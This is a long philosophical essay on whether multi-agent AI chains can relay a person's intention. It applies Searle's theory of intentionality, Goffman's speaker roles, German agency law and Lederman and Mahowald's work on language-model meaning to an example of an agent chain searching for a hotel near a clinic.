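# Whether machine intermediaries with only derived intentionality can relay a human intention

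## What do intention, intentionality and a chain of AI agents mean here?

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. A belief or a film can be about Paris, but Paris itself is not about anything. Many philosophers hold that only minds have this property in their own right. On that view, words, maps and machines have it because people make, use and interpret them. Intentionality of this kind is usually called derived intentionality.

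An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search. Unlike a map or a sentence, it can take in an instruction and write a new one for another agent, which may do the same. Several texts may therefore separate a person's instruction from the machine that acts. If everything in this chain is about something only because of people, does the person's aim reach the last agent unchanged? Or does each model alter the text slightly, so that the work comes to include aims nobody gave? The question involves two ideas, intention and intentionality, which are easy to confuse in English.

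### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a person's settled plan or aim to bring something about, such as finishing an article or staying near a relative in hospital. Intentionality, the property of being directed at something, covers far more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* attributes it to beliefs, desires, regrets, memories and perceptions. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) adds things outside the mind, such as poems, headlines, instructions, charts and computer programs.

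Intentions are one item on this long list, with no special standing. They have intentionality because an intention is about a future action or a state of affairs that the person means to see. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats the similarity between the two words as an old and purely terminological source of confusion. Translators of the philosopher Edmund Husserl write that an experience "intends" something when they mean only that it represents that thing.

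Something can have intentionality without having an intention. The needle of a fuel gauge, one of Speaks's examples, is about the petrol in the tank, but it has no plan. So a machine's state can be about a hotel without anyone or anything intending to book one. A plan can also be lost over a series of messages even though every message is still about hotels, prices and streets.

The American philosopher John Searle used the term *conditions of satisfaction* for whatever must happen, or be the case, for a belief, order, intention or similar state or utterance to succeed. A belief that it is raining succeeds if it is raining. An order to shut the window succeeds if the person who receives it shuts the window, and an intention to shut the window succeeds if the person who has it does so. Someone who understands the order knows what would count as obeying it, even if nobody ever obeys. A chain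 of agents *relays* an intention if it passes the intention on so that what is finally done carries it out. One can check this by comparing the outcome with the conditions of satisfaction of the person's intention.

### Original and derived intentionality

The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon, though nothing in the ink makes them so. On the view that Dennett and Haugeland describe, the marks are about him because they form a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to tell one another things about him. Sentences and pictures are, in their phrase, "prosthetic extensions of the minds of those who use them". The beliefs don't get their aboutness from anything else, so they have original intentionality. Speaks defines original intentionality more strictly, as intentionality that one cannot explain in terms of other things that have intentionality.

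Philosophers disagree about how the borrowing works. One well-developed account, which goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice, has two steps. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. Second, what a sentence means in a community depends on what its members mean, or would mean, by uttering it. On this account, a sentence gets its intentionality from speakers' intentions. Critics object that people also use language in private thought, and that some ordinary conversation involves no such intention. Speaks nonetheless finds widespread agreement, though not consensus, that linguistic meaning can be explained in some way through states of mind.

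Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the distinction with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only in so far as people designed it and meant it for their use. If its contents were put into a computer and its index turned into a question-answering system, the result would still be a tool, even if a naive user might feel in touch with another thinker. Its meaning would still be a by-product of the way people use it for their own ends, and it would have no goal beyond the "artificial and derived" one of answering correctly. A chess computer has the goal of beating the person who plays it, and some of its internal states are about the positions on the board, but by the same reasoning both the goal and the aboutness are derived. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but not really an argument, and they mean to deny the distinction it supports.

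Each of their machines has a person at the keyboard. They did not extend the example to machines that instruct one another, but the extension is small. Suppose the automated encyclopedia handled a hard question by sending its own question to another automated encyclopedia. The second machine would also have a derived goal, to answer the question it received. Yet perhaps no person ever had that question in mind. The reader at the keyboard asked a different question, maybe a similar one, and the second machine's goal derives from her only through a text that she did not write and will probably never see.

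### How one agent instructs another

Software with this structure is now common. Willison (March 2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of such tools, found it in coding products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, among others. The *orchestrator* is the agent that divides a task, a *subagent* is an agent that the orchestrator gives part of the task to, and a *link* is any agent in the resulting chain.

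Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a well-documented case. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes its behaviour, checked against the official documentation as it stood on 12 November 2026. According to the handbook, an ordinary subagent starts with its own standing instructions, the orchestrator's message delegating the task, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the state of the code and any packaged procedures named in its definition. It does not receive the conversation between the user and the orchestrator.

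According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the orchestrating model writes a new delegation message that summarises the task, and the subagent works from that message. Anthropic also warns developers who build on its toolkit that the only content they pass from parent to subagent is one string of text, so any earlier decision the subagent needs has to go into that string. A remark the user made earlier reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator includes it in the summary or the user also put it in one of the instruction files that most subagents load at the start.

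An ordinary subagent cannot go back to her, either. Anthropic does not give it the tool for asking the user questions, so when an instruction is ambiguous, the subagent has to resolve the ambiguity itself or mention it in its report. The report goes back up the chain, and the orchestrator may summarise it before she sees anything. Anthropic has a subagent treat messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction of its task, but no agent's message counts as the user's approval when the software is waiting for her permission.

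A chain can have more than two agents. By default, a Claude Code subagent can start other subagents, down to three layers below the conversation with the user, so a request can be rewritten three times. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allows one layer by default.

Some hand-overs include the earlier conversation. Claude Code also has a *fork*, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, and Soldani warns that the software now lets the model start one unprompted. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, a "handoff" lets the next agent take over with the whole previous conversation in view, unless the developer filters it. Starting fresh is therefore a design choice. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes the missing conversation as a benefit when one wants a second opinion, because the subagent does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the first discussion. The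 drawback, according to the same guide, is an added layer of indirection between the developer and the work.

Engineers who build such systems find the difficulty in the message that delegates the task. In *SemaClaw*, a paper on a framework for personal agents, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the interface between orchestrator and subagent as fundamentally a prompt, which the subagent interprets according to its own persona and context. They count this as a strength, because people can easily read and adapt a prompt, but also as a risk, because whether the task is specified correctly depends on how well the orchestrator expresses it. Ordinary software would instead use a typed contract, a form with fixed fields that a program can check.

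Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early case of the risk. The lead agent in that system at first wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each of these readings fits the words. Anthropic's engineers then taught the lead agent to write fuller instructions, with an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. This is an anecdote about models that have since been replaced, and it does not show how often such misreadings happen, but it does show that a short instruction can leave open which task is meant.

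### A hotel near the clinic

Zhu and colleagues mention travel planning among the tasks that people now hand to personal agents, and a simple example shows what might pass down a chain. A user asks her assistant, an AI agent, for a quiet hotel under £150 a night, within ten minutes' walk of the clinic where her father will have surgery. The assistant passes the search to a search agent, which asks a listings agent to check particular hotels. Only the assistant has its conversation with the user. The other two agents each start from a text that the agent above them wrote.

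Three things might be handed on: her words, their content, and the purpose behind them. The words are the string she typed. The content is what the string means, which a different string could express equally well, and it sets the conditions of satisfaction of her request: the hotel must be quiet, cost less than £150 a night and be within ten minutes' walk of that clinic. The purpose is what she wants the hotel for, which she does not state, though a reasonable guess is that she wants to reach her father quickly and get some sleep. Her request succeeds when an agent finds such a hotel, but her intention, if the guess is right, succeeds only when she is able to be near him.

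An assistant can pass on a person's exact words without passing on what she meant by them. Suppose it copies out her request exactly as she typed it, including "the clinic where my father will have surgery", but the clinic's name came up only earlier in the conversation. The listings agent cannot tell whose father this is or where he will be. It finds a different clinic in the same town that performs operations, and a quiet hotel beside it, so she ends up on the wrong side of town.

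The content of a request can be passed on even when its wording and purpose are lost. This time the search agent rewrites her request using none of her wording, but it fills in the clinic's name and keeps every condition. The listings agent returns a hotel that meets them all but locks its front door from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The hotel fits the content of her request but not its purpose, because she cannot leave the building if the clinic calls at 3 a.m.

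Finally, the purpose can survive when both are lost. The assistant might write only that the user needs a place to sleep from which she can reach a relative at any hour after the relative's operation, and the listings agent might return a guest room for families inside the clinic. The room is not in a hotel, so it fails the conditions of her request, though it may suit her better than any hotel would. But she may have asked for a hotel because she wanted a few hours away from the ward, in which case the assistant passed on a purpose that was never hers.

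Content is also easier to lose than these cases suggest. Dennett and Haugeland stress that what someone believes or hopes depends on how the belief or hope specifies its object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, a man who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man who hopes that Jones will marry his sister does not, in the ordinary sense, hope that the Mad Strangler will. Their point is about states of mind, but it also applies to instructions. If an agent replaces "the clinic where her father will have surgery" with a street address, the address refers to the same building and a search today gives the same hotels, but the two texts do not mean the same thing. If the surgeon moves the operation to another site, the description refers to the new building and the address still refers to the old one. Someone who has only the address also can't know that the request involved a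 father or an operation.

One way to picture such a chain is as a postal service carrying a letter. Her request gets its content from her, and the agents deliver it without needing to know what it says. Links may lose or distort part of the message, and one can find the damage by comparing what arrived with what she sent. Rewording is compatible with this picture, since a translator can change every word of a letter and still convey everything it says.

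On the rival picture, each link reinterprets the instruction. It receives a text that leaves much open, settles on one reading, and writes that reading out as the task. The listings agent then works from the search agent's version, which may contain an *addition*, a condition or aim that was not in the instruction the search agent received, such as a preference for hotels with breakfast. The new text may not show that the user set the price limit but not the breakfast preference. A chain like this could depart from her intention even though no link garbled anything.

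How the software works does not settle which picture is right. Ordinary subagents start from rewritten text, which seems to favour reinterpretation, but a rewriting can be faithful. A fork or a handoff that passes on the whole conversation looks more like a letter, but the agent that receives it still has to decide which of her remarks are relevant to the search.

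## How can a letter or a messenger carry an intention it does not have?

A letter has no intentions, yet people read letters and then do what the writers wanted. The postal picture of a chain of AI agents relies on this fact to suggest that software, too, might carry an intention without having one. John Searle's theory of intentionality explains how paper can do this. Searle did not discuss postal routes or chains of AI agents, so applying his theory to them goes beyond what he wrote.

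### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle set out his theory of intentionality in *Intentionality* (1983) and, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John* (1998), reaffirmed its general picture in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He uses three notions of intentionality. Only intrinsic intentionality, his name for original intentionality, belongs to mental states (Jafarov 2019, *Intentionality and Perception*). Searle thinks that brains produce intentionality, so "intrinsic" does not mean uncaused. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he calls intentionality a biological phenomenon and expects it to depend on the chemistry of living things, as lactation and photosynthesis do.

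On Searle's account, speech acts have derived intentionality, as sentences and maps do. Speech acts are the things people do by speaking or writing, such as stating, ordering and promising. They really are about things, but Baumgartner and Klawitter report in *Intentionality of perception* that, for Searle, a speech act can represent the world only because the mind already can. That is why he treats the philosophy of language as a branch of the philosophy of mind.

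As-if intentionality is only a way of describing things that have no aims or beliefs as though they did, as when someone says that water "wants" to run downhill. Searle's examples in his 1980 paper are a door that "knows" when to open because it has a photoelectric cell, and a thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature. He thinks people talk like this because tools are extensions of their purposes, but he denies that the door understands its cell's signals in the sense that he understands English.

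The door differs from the stream in one way that matters here. Nobody gave the stream a purpose, whereas someone installed the door to let people in. With an AI agent, as-if talk and derived meaning occur side by side. If Searle is right, the remark that a search agent "wants" a cheap hotel is a figure of speech, while the words "under £150 a night" in the agent's message have an ordinary English meaning, and it is the words that travel down the chain. (Dennett rejects Searle's contrast between people and machines altogether.)

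### How a speaker gives marks their meaning

Suppose a farmer writes to his neighbour, "I will pay you £900 for the mare." On Searle's account, which draws on the theory of speech acts, what the farmer does has a content and a force. The same content, that the farmer pays £900, could be promised, predicted or ordered. Mental states have the same structure, with a psychological mode such as belief or desire in place of the force.

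Most speech acts and mental states also have a direction of fit. A statement or belief has to match the world, and is wrong if it doesn't. With a promise, an order or an intention, the world has to come to match the words or the plan, so if the farmer never pays, the fault is in his conduct and not in his sentence.

For Searle, a writer means something by ink marks when she intentionally produces them and also imposes a further condition of satisfaction on them. The University of Western Ontario's *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on a chapter by Searle, describes these two layers of intention. A person who says "It is raining" and means it intends to produce those sounds, and also intends the sounds to have a condition of satisfaction, namely that it is raining. Someone who says the same words to test a microphone has only the first intention,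 so she succeeds if the sounds come out, whether or not it is raining.

According to the same notes, the speaker can do this because the words of a natural language already have derived intentionality. The farmer's sentence therefore depends both on the English speakers who gave "mare" and "pay" their meanings and on the farmer, who used the words to make this promise about this horse. As on Grice's account, the speaker also wants the hearer to recognise her intention. Jafarov notes that for Searle she also wants the hearer to recognise that the rules of their shared language are at work in what she says.

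Orders and intentions must meet a further condition, which makes them harder to relay. As Baumgartner and Klawitter report, someone who gives an order creates a reason for the hearer to act, and the hearer obeys only if he acts for that reason. Similarly, an intention must help cause what satisfies it. Suppose the farmer's letter falls out of the postbag, but the neighbour, who needs money, turns up that evening and offers the mare for £900. The farmer gets what he wanted, but not because of the letter. Likewise, if a listings agent in a chain returns the same hotel whatever anyone asks for, and that hotel happens to suit the user, the chain has not relayed her intention.

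### The Chinese Room

Searle argues against crediting the machine with intentionality of its own through a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. He aimed it at programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will presumably answer no, although this is not stated in the story, and Schank's programs could answer such questions too.

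Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules let him match symbols by shape alone and hand other symbols back. The people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely by running the program, because the program gives it nothing that he lacks.

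At Berkeley, Searle heard the reply that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can insist that a second system inside the man understands what he does not. Searle objects that this assumes what is in dispute, but his own confidence that no such system exists rests on what the man would notice about himself, which the defender considers irrelevant.

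Searle thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artefact with the causal powers of a brain could think as well. But he denies that running a program is enough by itself to produce thought. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him making the same claim in 2010 about both consciousness and intentionality. He holds that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program it, those who send it input and those who interpret its output.

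Searle designed the Chinese room as an argument about understanding, but it also illustrates a carrier that does not understand what it carries. People who read Chinese put in questions and get back answers that make sense to them, while the man inside does not know that the messages mention hamburgers. If Searle is right, the man's ignorance does not prevent this exchange.

### What a letter needs in order to succeed

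On this account, the farmer's letter needs no mind, and the postman who carries it need not be able to read, because only the farmer and his neighbour have to understand it. The farmer fixes what the marks mean when he writes them, the paper preserves the marks, and the neighbour works out from them what the farmer meant.

Each stage can fail. If the farmer writes £90 by mistake, perfect delivery won't correct the mistake. On the way, the paper has to preserve the features of the marks that the meaning depends on. A coffee stain in the margin or photocopying does no harm, but a smudge over one zero changes the offer. Finally, the neighbour has to be able to read English and know which mare the letter is about.

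That last requirement covers more than it seems to because, as Baumgartner and Klawitter explain, for Searle no intentional state has its conditions of satisfaction in isolation. They depend on the Network, a person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, and on the Background, a set of capacities and practices that do not themselves represent anything. The farmer's "the mare" picks out one animal because both men know that the neighbour has only one for sale. Neither needs to be told that payment means money, or that the seller will hand over a live horse. None of this is written in the letter. A short letter between neighbours works because the reader already has most of what the writer left out, and the same letter might be useless to a stranger even if it arrived intact.

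German law treats a posted letter in a similar way. Section 130 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, covers declarations of intent made to absent people. A declaration of intent is a statement meant to bring about a legal result, such as an offer to buy a horse. It takes effect when it reaches the other person, even if the writer has died since making it. A letter can therefore bind an estate when the mind that gave it its meaning no longer exists. A revocation works only if it arrives before the letter or with it.

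### Where the carrier begins to contribute

The farmer has other ways of making his offer. He could send a boy who has learned the sentence by heart. If the neighbour prefers to speak Welsh, he could send an interpreter. Or he could ask his sister to go and get him the mare at a fair price.

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divided the ordinary notion of a speaker into roles that fit these cases well. The *animator* produces the sounds. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud animates words that another person chose and stands behind.

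The boy is only an animator, and the farmer remains both author and principal. Goffman calls the animator a "talking machine" and treats the role as a function in a communication system, not a full social role. The role requires no understanding, so the boy could memorise the offer in a language he doesn't speak. But a spoken message leaves more room for additions than a written one. Goffman points out that a speaker can mock someone by repeating their words in a strident pitch. *Interactive Footing* (2007) examines a story in which Ann repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Don is the author of the remark and has to answer for it, but in reporting it Ann also takes a stance towards what he did by saying it. If the boy smirks when he says "£900", the neighbour may hear an insult the farmer didn't intend.

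The interpreter chooses every word that the neighbour hears. Goffman lists simultaneous translation among the cases in which people speak for someone else in that person's words, but by his own definition the interpreter does part of the author's work, because she selects the Welsh words for the sentiment the farmer has selected. Her translation can be faithful because, as Searle stresses in the 1980 paper, a belief is defined by its content, and people can express the same belief in indefinitely many ways in different languages. A letter keeps its content only by keeping its form, but an interpreter replaces all the words and must keep the content the same by some other means. Human interpreters do it by understanding what they hear.

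Even a careful interpreter sometimes has to add something. Goffman mentions that in many languages the choice of a second-person pronoun helps establish the relationship between the speaker and the person addressed. Welsh has a familiar *ti* and a more formal *chi*. The farmer's English "you" doesn't distinguish between them, so the interpreter has to pick one when she translates it.

The sister decides what to say. Suppose she offers £950 and agrees to leave the foal with its mother until it is weaned. The farmer is the principal, since he sent her and is committed to the deal, but his commitment doesn't depend on her words expressing a thought of his. He may never have thought about the foal. His intention to buy the mare at a fair price may well succeed, but the condition about the foal is an addition that he left her free to make. The important step is therefore from choosing words for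 a sentiment to choosing the sentiment, though the Welsh pronoun shows that the two can't always be separated.

An AI agent in a chain can act as all these carriers in a single message. It may copy the user's price limit exactly, reword her other conditions, and add a preference for breakfast. Goffman's remarks on embedding help to explain why the next agent can't easily tell these apart. People commonly take a bare order such as "Shut the window" to express the speaker's own present desire. "She said to shut the window" presents the desire as another person's, and speakers can embed one such report inside another. The lead agent in Anthropic's early research system gave a bare order when it wrote "research the semiconductor shortage". Had the assistant written "she asked for a quiet hotel under £150, and I suggest one with breakfast", the search agent could have told the user's conditions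 from the assistant's suggestion, though the report of her conditions could still have been inaccurate.

The agent at the end of the chain acts rather than speaks, but Goffman's roles can apply to actions too. Sidnell notes in *Reframing Footing* that the anthropologist Paul Kockelman has suggested extending them from speech to all forms of human action. If we also extend them to software, we can ask which machine made a hotel booking, what determined its details, and who is committed to pay.

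### Messenger and representative in German law

The German Civil Code makes a distinction close to the one between the boy and the sister. Someone who delivers the farmer's offer transmits the farmer's own declaration of intent. Section 120 covers errors by "the person or facilities used for its transmission", which is broad enough to include a telegraph line. Lawyers commonly call this person a messenger, though the section does not use the word. The Swiss provision on the same problem, in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), does use it. A representative, by contrast, makes her own declaration. Under section 164, it takes effect directly for and against the farmer if she makes it in his name and within the power he gave her.

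The difference determines whose state of mind counts. When the legal consequences of a declaration depend on what someone knew or on a defect in someone's intent, the representative's state of mind counts under Section 166, not that of the person she represents. If the sister knows that the mare is lame, her knowledge counts for the purchase, whereas the boy's would not, because he makes no declaration of his own. The section makes an exception when a representative follows specific instructions. The sister is then carrying out the farmer's decision, so he can't rely on her ignorance of something he knew himself.

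The law also requires a representative, but not a messenger, to have at least limited legal capacity. A schoolchild, for example, has limited capacity and may represent someone. But a child under seven has no legal capacity, and any declaration by such a child is invalid under sections 104 and 105 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*. A five-year-old therefore can't represent the farmer but could deliver his offer, because the declaration would be the farmer's.

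Suppose the boy garbles the message and tells the neighbour £1,900. Section 120 treats this as though the farmer had made the mistake himself. He can avoid the offer (cancel it from the outset) if he would not have made it had he known the facts and considered the matter sensibly, but he must act without undue delay once he finds out. If he cancels, he must compensate the neighbour for any loss from relying on the offer, up to what the offer would have been worth to the neighbour, unless the neighbour knew or ought to have known of the mistake. If he does nothing, the offer stands at £1,900. Swiss law also applies its rules on error to an offer that a messenger has communicated incorrectly.

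If the farmer had told his sister, as his representative, to spend no more than £900, a contract at £950 would exceed her power and bind him only if he ratified it. If he refused, section 179 would generally make her liable to the neighbour.

These rules distribute risk between people who rely on one another's messages, but they don't settle what anyone meant. The £1,900 offer is legally the farmer's until he cancels it, though he never intended it, and by Searle's conditions the boy failed to carry the farmer's intention. Still, the two legal categories help show why AI agents are difficult to classify. Software that forwards an email looks like a facility for transmission. An assistant that chooses the terms of a request does the same sort of work as the sister, but her role is to make a declaration of intent, and on Searle's view the assistant has no intent to declare. The assistant therefore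 doesn't fit easily into either category, and who should pay when it goes wrong is a separate question.

### Is a chain of models only a longer postal route?

A follower of Searle can make a strong case that all the meaning in the chain comes from people: the user who made the request, the speakers who gave English words their meanings, the engineers who built the system, and whoever reads the result. On this view, the models contribute no intentionality of their own, just as the rules in the Chinese Room add nothing to the man's understanding of Chinese. Further models add no more than the first did, just as ten postmen who cannot read a letter can deliver it as well as one can.

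Rewording does not refute this. A telegraph office turned letters into electrical pulses and back into letters, and nobody supposed that the wire had interpreted the telegram. On this view, when a subagent searches for the wrong thing, the chain has garbled a message, as the boy did with the price. This is an error only because it departs from the user's intention, and no other intention can compete with it because nothing else in the chain can have one.

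Much of this is right if Searle's premises are. But a letter isn't rewritten at each stop, as a request passed between AI agents can be, and the telegraph comparison hides this difference. Telegraph operators used a code agreed in advance, with a signal for each letter, so anyone with the code book could recover the original text and check for mistakes. No such code connects the user's request for a quiet hotel near the clinic with the message her assistant writes to the search agent. The assistant could write many different messages in response to the same request, some with conditions that others lack. Many different requests could also have led to the same message, so nobody can recover her request from the message alone.

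On Searle's account, marks come to mean something in a particular use when a person produces them and intends them to have certain conditions of satisfaction. The user did this for the sentence she typed but not for the assistant's message to the search agent, and the engineers could not have done it for a message they didn't foresee. The sentences in that message have their usual English meanings, but no person meant something by them as the farmer meant something by his. A Searlean can answer that the user meant, in advance, whatever the system would write on her behalf, though this makes her more like the farmer sending his sister than like a person posting a letter. Searle's remarks on letters and adding machines leave open whether text that a model composes still has a human meaning in some other way.

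Even if no rival aim can enter, the message can still change. Suppose the assistant adds "with breakfast" and the search agent discards the one quiet hotel beside the clinic because it doesn't serve any. If Searle is right, neither machine wanted breakfast, but the added condition still determined which hotel the user heard about. A smudge has no aims either, and it can turn £900 into £90. A carrier's lack of aims is a reason not to credit it with an addition, but it doesn't guarantee that the carrier added nothing. Paper is reliable because it leaves the marks alone, and the boy is reliable so long as he repeats them. We need some other reason to trust a model that writes a new message at each stop.

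## Do words that a model composes itself still carry a human meaning?

A photocopy of a letter means what the letter means, although nobody meant anything by the copy. If a model's own sentences inherit their meaning in a similar way, a completely new message from an assistant to a search agent could still get its meaning from people. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how this could work, then describe a kind of text that is hard to account for in this way.

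### From the photocopier to the language model

Lederman and Mahowald start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's proposal that language models are a "cultural technology", like the library or the printing press. Such a technology spreads what people have written without adding ideas of its own. Lederman and Mahowald sharpen this into a view they call *bibliotechnism*, from the Greek words for book and skill. It holds that language models are cultural technologies with no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their output has to come from somewhere else.

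The argument is about *inscriptions*, particular occurrences of a word or sentence. If a teacher writes "Shakespeare" five times on a blackboard, there is one word and five inscriptions. When a biographer writes the name, her inscription has *basic* meaning, which by stipulation only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same name on page 131 of the thousandth printed copy has *derivative* meaning. It refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the chain, so if a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

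Lederman and Mahowald work up from a photocopier, which only copies, to a machine that composes its own text. The simplest language models, called n-gram models, choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words and what usually followed them in the training text. A model that uses the preceding thousand words will in practice copy out whole passages, and its output has meaning just as a photocopy does. A model that uses no preceding words copies single words at random. Each word still traces back to someone's use of it, so "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, but the string as a whole is nearly always gibberish. Very rarely, it will be "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that even this string has no meaning as a sentence, because only luck put the words in that order, much as the wind might blow sand into the shape of a sentence. The string lacks what they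 call "glue", something in its history that binds the words together.

An imaginary program shows where glue could come from. It takes a sentence that someone wrote and replaces each name with another drawn at random from its data. From the sentence about Shakespeare it might make "Plato was born in 1564", which perhaps nobody had ever thought before. The new sentence is false, so it must be meaningful. Its name comes from the data, but its form comes from the original sentence, and the program reliably passes that form on. Lederman and Mahowald say that the program is *causally sensitive* to the grammar of its input. By their rough test, a program is causally sensitive to a property if it would reliably produce output with the property when given input that has it, and output without the property when given input that lacks it.

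A model's new sentences need more than grammar to be meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose intelligibility instead. In the published version of their paper, they count a string as intelligible in a language if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of that language. Current models seem to have this property and to get it from their training text. They nearly always produce text that people can understand, and they would presumably produce gibberish if engineers had trained them on gibberish. On this account, a new sentence from a model is meaningful because its words come from words that people wrote and its intelligibility comes from that of the training text. The sentence need not be true, since "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is false but intelligible.

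A machine's inner workings do not affect whether its output carries meaning. A photocopier responds to ink, not to words, but its copies are meaningful as long as it reliably reproduces the words on the original.

Lederman and Mahowald do not discuss agents that instruct one another, but extending their account to a chain of agents gives a partial answer for the hotel search. If the assistant asks the search agent for a quiet hotel with breakfast, "quiet" and "breakfast" mean what they do because of English speakers in general, and the user is only one of them. The two-part test, applied to a single condition, can show whether that condition came from her. If the assistant writes "under £150" because she did, and would have written "under £120" if she had said that, the price limit reached the message from her. "With breakfast" fails the second half of the test, because it appears even though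 she never mentioned it. Both phrases are intelligible and descend from human writing, so derivative meaning can explain why an addition means something without making it hers. Lederman and Mahowald argue only that language models are sensitive to one very general property of a very large body of text, whereas a photocopier is sensitive to every legible mark on the page.

### Names that nobody has used before

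Lederman and Mahowald doubt that inheritance fully explains how a model's words refer, because models can coin names. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent a name for that person and give true facts so that they could guess who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", born in the eighteenth century, who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used that name for him in the training text, so the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference.

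In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then describes the picture using those names. People had written about Robespierre before, but neither these names nor the things they stand for existed until the model produced them. Lederman and Mahowald do not report a systematic test of this task. They expect models to manage it, because other researchers had shown models drawing and manipulating pictures in code, and they ask what would follow. They call the difficulty this raises the *novel reference problem*.

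Made-up names could be quite ordinary in a chain of agents, since agents that divide up work need labels for the parts. Suppose the assistant sorts the streets around the clinic and tells the search agent to start with "the lantern streets", a name it made up, and that nobody has used before, for three streets set back from the main road. What makes the label stand for those three streets?

### Four places to look for a human intention

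If bibliotechnism is right, each of these names must depend on a person's intention. Lederman and Mahowald look for that intention at four points between the building of a model and the reading of its output.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people rate its answers and then adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think this step can connect a model's words to the world, because the raters hold the model to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training also write text that seems meaningful. They conjecture that such models could handle invented names well enough for those names to have as strong a claim to meaning as the names that rated models use. Grindrod (2024) similarly objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that rating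 makes a comparatively small difference to what a model can do, so it would be odd if it alone gave the model's words meaning.

The makers' intentions are another possible source of meaning. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading stands for that temperature because the makers decided in advance what each reading would stand for. Perhaps the makers of a language model likewise intended whatever it wrote to have its usual meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) defends a view of this kind, on which a model's sentences can be true or false because its programmers designed it to produce true sentences relevant to particular queries. Lederman and Mahowald imagine one team building a model to measure how probable sentences are and another team building the same model as a chatbot. They find it odd that, on the makers' view, only the chatbot's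 text would mean anything. A defender of the view could accept this result. If someone made a glass tube of mercury as an ornament, we might well say that it showed no temperature, even if its column stood at the same height as a thermometer's.

The person who wrote the prompt is a more obvious candidate, since they asked for the invented name and presumably intended it to refer to the person the rest of the answer described. But suppose someone feeds a model random strings, with no intention about what comes out, and one of them happens to be the request about a historical figure. The model gives the same answer as before. Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although nobody had asked for anything.

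The remaining possible source of meaning is the reader. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a text can be meaningful because of how readers would understand it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for a bibliotechnist, but they worry that a reader can understand a sentence written by the wind just as easily. The theory therefore needs some other way to distinguish accidental marks from meaningful text.

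Most of these objections rest on a judgement about an imagined case, and a bibliotechnist may judge the case differently. She could also say that old words in new combinations have derivative meaning while newly coined names have none. Lederman and Mahowald think it counts against this reply that the names do seem to mean something. They find it simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They take the case as evidence of this intention by drawing on interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and intentions explain its behaviour well. If the model does have this intention, it is doing more than copying.

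### The same four places inside a chain

Lederman and Mahowald assume that a person writes the prompt, and in their examples a person also reads the answer. When an assistant writes to a search agent, both the writer and the reader are models. If models have no intentions, neither can supply one for the message. The intention could then come only from the people who made the models or rated their outputs, and they finished that work before anyone needed a name for three streets near a clinic.

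The user's original request does not always supply the missing intention. She did not ask for a label, and she may not know that her assistant writes to other agents. She might still have a general intention, like the thermometer maker's, that the system's words should stand for whatever they need to stand for to find her a hotel. But this is too vague to settle whether "the lantern streets" are three streets or four. The corresponding intention works for "Marion Starlight" only because it comes with a rule that the name belongs to the person described in the surrounding text, and the text describes Robespierre in some detail. If the assistant's message lists the three streets next to the label, the same rule can settle which streets the label stands for. If the list is only in the assistant's own working notes, the message doesn't identify the streets, and no intention of the user's picks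 them out.

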